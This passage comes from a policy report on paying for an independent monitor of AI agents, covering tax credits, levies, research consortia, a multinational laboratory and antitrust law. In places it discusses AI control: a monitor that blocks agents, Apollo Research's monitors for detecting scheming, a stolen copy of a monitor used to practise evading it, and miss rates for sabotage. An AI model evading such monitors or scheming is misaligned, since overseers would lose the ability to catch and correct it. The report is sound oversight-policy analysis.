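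ARI's outline leaves open whether a developer that raises its safety spending would get the credit on all of that spending or only on the increase. If a developer raised its spending from $400 million to $500 million, a credit on the increase would be worth $25 million. A credit on all the spending would be worth $125 million, so taxpayers would be giving the developer more than the $100 million it had added for research.

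Applying it only to increases in spending is much cheaper, but gives a company a reason to raise its spending a little each year when a large increase might be more useful. A developer that spent $1.3 billion building the middle-case monitor in one year, and then $590 million a year on retraining, would get nothing in the second year because its spending had fallen.

The credit has advantages over a levy. Developers would be much less likely to oppose it, and it needs no new public body. It also leaves the research to the people who know the newest models best. The duty to publish would let outsiders use the findings to improve their own monitors.

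However, ARI's list of qualifying research is very broad, with eight areas that include data privacy and collaboration between people and AI. A developer could relabel a lot of ordinary product work to fit. OpenAI's 20% pledge has the same weakness. A tax credit is also worth little to a loss-making company that owes no tax, unless the government pays it out in cash or lets the company use it in a later year.

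The credit's main drawback for an oversight-only model is that the developer remains in charge. The credit could cover up to $325 million of the middle-case monitor's cost, but the company would still choose the design, set the threshold and decide which agents to connect. ARI presents the credit as a way to correct commercial pressure, and it may well lead to more research. But it would not make the overseer independent unless Congress extended it to money that developers give to outside bodies they don't control.

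A legislature could adopt both a levy and a credit, since they pay for different things. But it shouldn't let developers deduct their own safety spending from the levy. At a 1% rate, a company with $50 billion in revenue would owe $500 million. Running an in-house monitor on 5% of its traffic could cost about $530 million a year in the middle case, so the deduction would reduce its payment to zero and leave the outside monitor with nothing from that company.

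## Consortia of companies and of governments

Since 1980, vehicle makers and the US government have jointly paid for research into the harm exhaust fumes do. AI developers and governments have begun to pool money for safety research too, and some researchers want several countries to build an AI laboratory together. The existing funds are useful examples of how to keep research independent, but they are far too small to pay for training a frontier-scale monitor.

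### The Health Effects Institute

The Health Effects Institute (HEI) is an American non-profit that studies how air pollution affects people. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the car industry set it up as a public-private partnership, according to a grant description on HigherGov. Each side had reason to distrust research the other paid for, whether a carmaker's study that found exhaust harmless or an EPA study that supported a stricter limit. The institute's *HEI Sponsors* describes its funding as typically balanced between the EPA and the industry.

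One committee at the Health Effects Institute (HEI) plans the research and selects the studies. When a study ends, a second committee that had no part in choosing it assesses the results, and HEI publishes that assessment with the researchers' report. The *HEI Annual Report 2025* shows that every member of both committees works at a university. In the year to June 2025, HEI spent $4.8 million on its main studies and only $0.4 million on reviewing them.

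HEI's best-known test came after the EPA tightened its air pollution standards in 1997. The agency had relied on the Harvard Six Cities Study and an American Cancer Society study, which linked fine particles in the air to higher death rates. Lawmakers and industry groups questioned both studies, but the researchers had promised their participants privacy and couldn't publish the records. HEI arranged access for an independent team, which checked the data, repeated the calculations and tried other statistical methods. Its report, published in 2000, confirmed the original findings without exposing anyone's records.

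Carmakers had therefore helped pay for an institute that confirmed the case for limits on their own products. HEI's other main funder, the EPA, wanted the opposite result, so any finding would have disappointed one of them. This is only one case, but it supports the idea that an overseer is safest with funders whose interests conflict. The same method could also help protect developers' secrets, since an independent team could test a monitor on a developer's private incident records and publish the results without the records.

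The balance between HEI's funders has slipped recently:

| HEI's income, year to June | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| EPA grants for the main air pollution programme | $4.3 million | $2.2 million |
| EPA contracts for energy research | $2.4 million | $5.1 million |
| Industry contributions | $5.3 million | $5.3 million |
| Everything else | $1.0 million | $0.6 million |
| **Total** | **$13.0 million** | **$13.3 million** |

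The EPA paid more in total, but its grants for the main programme fell by almost half. HEI also spent about $2.5 million more than it received in 2025, and its net assets fell to $5.9 million, enough to cover deficits of that size for a little over two years. HEI doesn't seem to have published accounts for the year to June 2026. But the grant description on HigherGov commits EPA money to HEI's research plan for 2025 to 2030, so the agency hasn't stopped funding HEI altogether.

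Carmakers kept paying when the EPA's grants fell. Under a strict matching rule, in which each side pays only as much as the other, they would have cut their contribution too. A monitor's funders should avoid such a rule. If governments and developers each paid half of the $590 million for a yearly retraining, the monitor would lose about $140 million from a cut like the EPA's, and strict matching would double the loss.

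If the six developers in the White House Accord split half the cost of building the middle-case monitor, each would pay about $108 million, roughly what Anthropic spends on computing and infrastructure in a day. A second funder with opposing interests is harder to find, since many governments want their AI industries to grow. Insurers might be better, because they would have to pay for some of the accidents. A monitor also needs access to developers' systems, whereas HEI's researchers can measure the air without a carmaker's permission.

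### Two funds for AI safety research

The AI Safety Fund began in October 2023 with a little over $10 million. The money came from the founding members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association (Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI), and from donors including Schmidt Sciences and Jaan Tallinn, according to the forum's *AI Safety Fund*. The whole fund equals about two hours of Anthropic's current spending on computing and infrastructure.

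An outside organisation, the Meridian Institute, at first ran the AI Safety Fund independently, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants*. In June 2025 Meridian announced that it was closing, and the Forum has managed the fund itself since then. The companies' own association now runs a fund that pays for research on their products, which weakens the fund's independence even if nobody planned it. A monitor's founding agreement should name a replacement in case its independent administrator closes.

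The latest round of the AI Safety Fund gave just over $5 million to 11 projects, chosen from more than 100 proposals. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* includes one directly relevant project, in which Apollo Research is building "black box" monitors to detect scheming by frontier agents. These monitors use only what an agent does and writes, not its internal activity. Other grants pay for tests of whether agents could help with biological or cyber attacks. The Forum plans to spend the remaining money on narrow projects and hasn't announced new contributions to the fund.

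Britain's Alignment Project is larger and government-run. The UK AI Security Institute launched it in July 2025 with more than £15 million for research on making AI systems act as people intend. By February 2026 it had £27 million (about $36 million), including £5.6 million from OpenAI, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Other contributors include Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business, Australia's AI safety institute, and several charities and investors. Canada put in C$1 million through the research organisation CIFAR (BetaKit's *Canada’s AI safety institute pledges $1 million to UK counterpart*).

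The contributors fund projects chosen through competitive review. The UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* describes more than 800 applications from 42 countries. Staff assessed them all and shortlisted 101, which expert reviewers and a moderation board examined in depth. Sixty won grants. One grant pays economists at Yale and MIT to study how rules and incentives could keep advanced AI under control, and another pays physicists at Stanford to make the results of training more predictable.

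LawZero also won a grant to develop Scientist AI. Its founder, Bengio, is one of the experts advising the UK AI Security Institute on the fund's direction. The institute doesn't say the advisers choose individual grants, but it should say whether Bengio had any part in this one. HEI's rule that one group selects and another reviews would help here.

The two funds together hold about $46 million, a quarter of the $190 million that one training run of 10^26 operations would cost. Their combined money would be enough to adapt an open-weight model into a monitor, but it is spread over dozens of projects. The Alignment Project's grants range from £50,000 to £1 million. The four Canadian projects get C$165,000 each for a year, with a possible second year, plus some computing (CIFAR (2026)).

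Grantees also can't count on further rounds. In February 2026 the British government promised a second round that summer, but according to the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project*, applications are now closed and a similar programme is unlikely in 2026. Researchers can usually look for another grant, but a monitor that couldn't be retrained for lack of money would soon fall behind the agents it watched.

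The Alignment Project shows that rival developers will pay into a government-run fund. Judging by the public terms, none of them gets a veto over the findings in return. But the sums are too small to indicate whether the same companies would pay $100 million each for a monitor that could block their own agents.

### A laboratory owned by several governments

Bengio would prefer the most advanced AI to be funded by a coalition of perhaps ten governments, none of which could control it alone. He told 80,000 Hours that companies and countries face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each cuts corners on safety to keep up, although all would be better off if nobody did. The coalition would make a treaty with ways to verify compliance, so that countries could join without trusting each other. Companies could do some of the work, but governments would make the decisions. The coalition would eventually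 admit all other countries, including those that aren't democracies.

Wiblin worried that the leaders of these governments might use the AI against their own people. A monitor that only estimates harm is less useful to a would-be dictator than a general agent. But an honest predictor is easy to turn into an agent, so the treaty would have to forbid that and let outsiders check compliance.

Other researchers have proposed similar projects for economic reasons. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) cites CERN (the European particle physics laboratory) and the aircraft maker Airbus as precedents. It proposes that countries between the two AI superpowers build frontier AI together before they become more dependent on American and Chinese companies. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* is more cautious about scale, because five American technology companies are expected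 to invest more than $700 billion in 2026, much of it in AI infrastructure, and no coalition of middle powers could match that. An oversight-only model needs much less. The middle-case monitor would cost under 0.2% of that sum to build.

The most detailed plan is *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025), from the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank. It proposes a European laboratory for trustworthy general-purpose AI. The budget of €30 billion to €35 billion over three years comes from the think tank's earlier report, *CERN for AI* (International Center for Future Generations, 2024). About €25 billion would go on data centres. The EU, member countries and private partners would provide most of the money at the start, and the laboratory could later earn more by licensing its models and renting out spare computing capacity.

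Full members would pay the most, vote, and have access to sensitive research. Partial members would pay less and take part only in work that needs less security. Petropoulos and colleagues want Britain, Switzerland and Canada to join the European founders. Each country would have one representative on the governing board, votes would be weighted partly by investment, and major decisions would need a weighted supermajority. A European Commission representative might break ties. Companies could advise but not vote. The board would appoint an executive director to make daily decisions, and two groups of independent experts would check the laboratory's direction and its plans to release models.

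This laboratory would develop frontier models and license them to companies, so it would need oversight like any other developer and wouldn't be an independent overseer. But building a monitor would take only about 4% of its budget, and the plan reserves at least a quarter of its resources for basic research on making AI reliable and understandable. A coalition that wanted only a monitor could copy the laboratory's membership and voting rules and leave out the rest of the plan.

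### Splitting the bill between ten countries

Suppose ten countries share the middle-case cost of building a monitor and retraining it four times, which averages $730 million a year over five years. Each pays in proportion to its national income, here approximated by rough 2025 figures for gross domestic product (GDP):

payment = yearly cost × the country's GDP ÷ the ten countries' combined GDP

The plan for a CERN for AI doesn't specify exactly how much votes should depend on investment. In one example, the countries split half of the votes equally and the other half in proportion to what they pay.

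| | GDP | Payment per year | Share of votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | $5.0 trillion | $162 million | 16.1% |
| Britain | $4.0 trillion | $129 million | 13.8% |
| France | $3.4 trillion | $110 million | 12.5% |
| Italy | $2.5 trillion | $81 million | 10.5% |
| Canada | $2.3 trillion | $74 million | 10.1% |
| Spain | $1.9 trillion | $61 million | 9.2% |
| Netherlands | $1.3 trillion | $42 million | 7.9% |
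| Switzerland | $1.0 trillion | $32 million | 7.2% |
| Sweden | $0.7 trillion | $23 million | 6.5% |
| Norway | $0.5 trillion | $16 million | 6.1% |

Every country would pay about 0.003% of its GDP, which is affordable but much more than governments spend now. Canada and Germany would together pay $236 million a year, about five times the yearly amount of their joint grant to LawZero if that grant lasts five years.

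A two-thirds majority for major decisions would require at least six countries to agree. If votes depended entirely on payment, five would be enough, and Germany and Britain together could block any major decision. Under the mixed rule, they would need a third country to do so.

Three countries could still be enough to block the publication of an embarrassing finding. France and Canada each have a well-known developer, Mistral in France and Cohere in Canada. If the monitor found a serious fault in Mistral's agents and publication needed a two-thirds vote, France could block publication with the support of Germany and Canada. The board should vote on budgets and membership, and the monitor's operator should be able to publish findings without asking the board.

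### Problems a coalition would have to solve

Norway could save $16 million a year by staying out, and it would still benefit if the monitor prevented a disaster elsewhere. If every country reasoned this way, nobody would pay. One solution is to make the agreement take effect only when countries responsible for 90% of the cost have signed. None of the five largest payers could then stay out without stopping the project, so they couldn't count on the others to pay for them. Smaller countries could still free ride, but the coalition could encourage them to join by offering members' banks and hospitals cheaper use of the monitor. Long commitments would also help. Petropoulos and colleagues point out that the original CERN's members commit to funding it for at least seven years. That would be long enough to build the monitor and retrain it six times.

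If Germany left anyway, the other nine would each have to pay 28% more. They could keep a reserve or require a departing member to pay for another year or two.

Setting up an international organisation usually takes years. Petropoulos and colleagues suggest an EU Joint Undertaking, a legal body that can combine public and private money, admit countries outside the EU and pay competitive salaries. Arab News' *Public AI is the new multilateralism* argues that countries can avoid lengthy treaty negotiations by sharing infrastructure, citing the coalition behind Apertus. Canada and Australia took a similar shortcut by backing the Alignment Project, a fund that Britain runs. A monitor could start the same way, with one country hosting it and the others paying under contract. The host would have more power at first, so the contracts should include a date for handing control to a joint board.

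The coalition would also need to decide where to keep the model. A host government could seize it, and anyone who stole a copy could use it to practise evading the monitor. Keeping copies in several countries would protect against seizure but make theft more likely. If each copy had a 2% chance of being stolen in a given year, the chance of at least one theft would be 18% with ten copies and 6% with three. Two or three well-protected copies seem a reasonable compromise. Other members could send actions to the monitor and receive its estimates without holding the model. Petropoulos and colleagues would similarly keep the most sensitive work with in-house teams at a central site.

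Members would also argue about which country got the jobs and contracts. Petropoulos and colleagues propose spreading the less sensitive research across Europe, which makes sense for a laboratory with many programmes. But a monitor depends on one large training run, and splitting the run between countries for political reasons would make it slower and more expensive.

If everyone relied on the same monitor, an agent that learned to fool it in one place could fool it everywhere. If that monitor missed 5% of a certain kind of sabotage, adding a second that also missed 5%, but for unrelated reasons, would reduce the combined miss rate to 0.25%. Monitors trained on similar data would share many weaknesses, so the actual rate would be between 0.25% and 5%. A second frontier-scale model would roughly double the cost, but the coalition could add a much cheaper monitor adapted from an open-weight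 model. Developers should also keep their own monitors running.

A more ordinary danger is a faulty update, which could stop agents at thousands of businesses at once or leave them running unchecked. The operator could reduce this risk by trying each update on a few customers first and keeping the previous version ready to restore.

Paying for a monitor together wouldn't give the coalition access to developers' internal systems. Bello (2026) argues in *Canada and Europe Need a Way to See the AI They Cannot* that Canada and the EU should jointly demand to see more of the most capable models, which are often unreleased. Ten countries can offer or withhold more customers than one, so they would have a better chance of getting access. In November 2026, Canada joined other governments and developers, including Anthropic and OpenAI, in an international declaration on AI safety and security (Nichols,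 2026, *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*). A coalition could ask those developers to follow the declaration with a binding agreement to connect a monitor.

### Antitrust law and joint funding by developers

Companies that work together on safety must also comply with antitrust law, which limits agreements between competitors. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement (Associated Press, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*). Dario Amodei of Anthropic had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while OpenAI's Sam Altman had said that safety work needn't wait for one.

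The main American antitrust law, the Sherman Act, bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts are especially hostile to agreements between rivals to produce less, because customers then have less choice and may pay more. An agreement to slow AI development could look like one of these, even if the companies made it for safety reasons. But the subscribers will have to prove that there was an agreement, and similar public statements by several executives don't prove that.

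Developers that jointly paid for a monitor would still compete on everything else, including when to train and release their models and how much to charge. Courts normally judge this kind of joint project by weighing its benefits against any harm to competition. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act requires this approach for joint research. Under the Act, companies that notify the government of their project generally owe only actual damages if they lose an antitrust suit, instead of the usual triple damages.

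The rules attached to the monitor could still create a problem. If six developers agreed not to release any model until the monitor could catch 99% of that model's planted violations, they might all have to wait, which is much closer to an agreement to slow down. A regulator could impose the same requirement without any agreement among the developers, which is a good reason to leave release rules and thresholds to a public body. The monitor's operator would also learn about unreleased models and must not pass that information to rival developers. New developers should be able to join on the same terms, because if customers insisted on the monitor, developers without access to it could be shut out of the market.

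Joint safety work can also reduce competition to make products safer. In 1969 the US Justice Department sued the big American carmakers over an agreement to cooperate on pollution controls, alleging that they had used it to delay better equipment. The companies settled without admitting wrongdoing. Developers who share a monitor could similarly agree not to build a stricter one. Their contract should leave each member free to spend more on its own monitoring and to advertise the results.

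A new antitrust exemption may not be necessary. In *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the US Chamber of Commerce reports that most of the antitrust experts who answered its question opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Developers can already ask the Justice Department whether it would challenge a planned project, and should do so before committing hundreds of millions of dollars. A favourable answer wouldn't stop private customers from suing. A compulsory levy would carry less antitrust risk, because the law would make each developer pay without any agreement between them.
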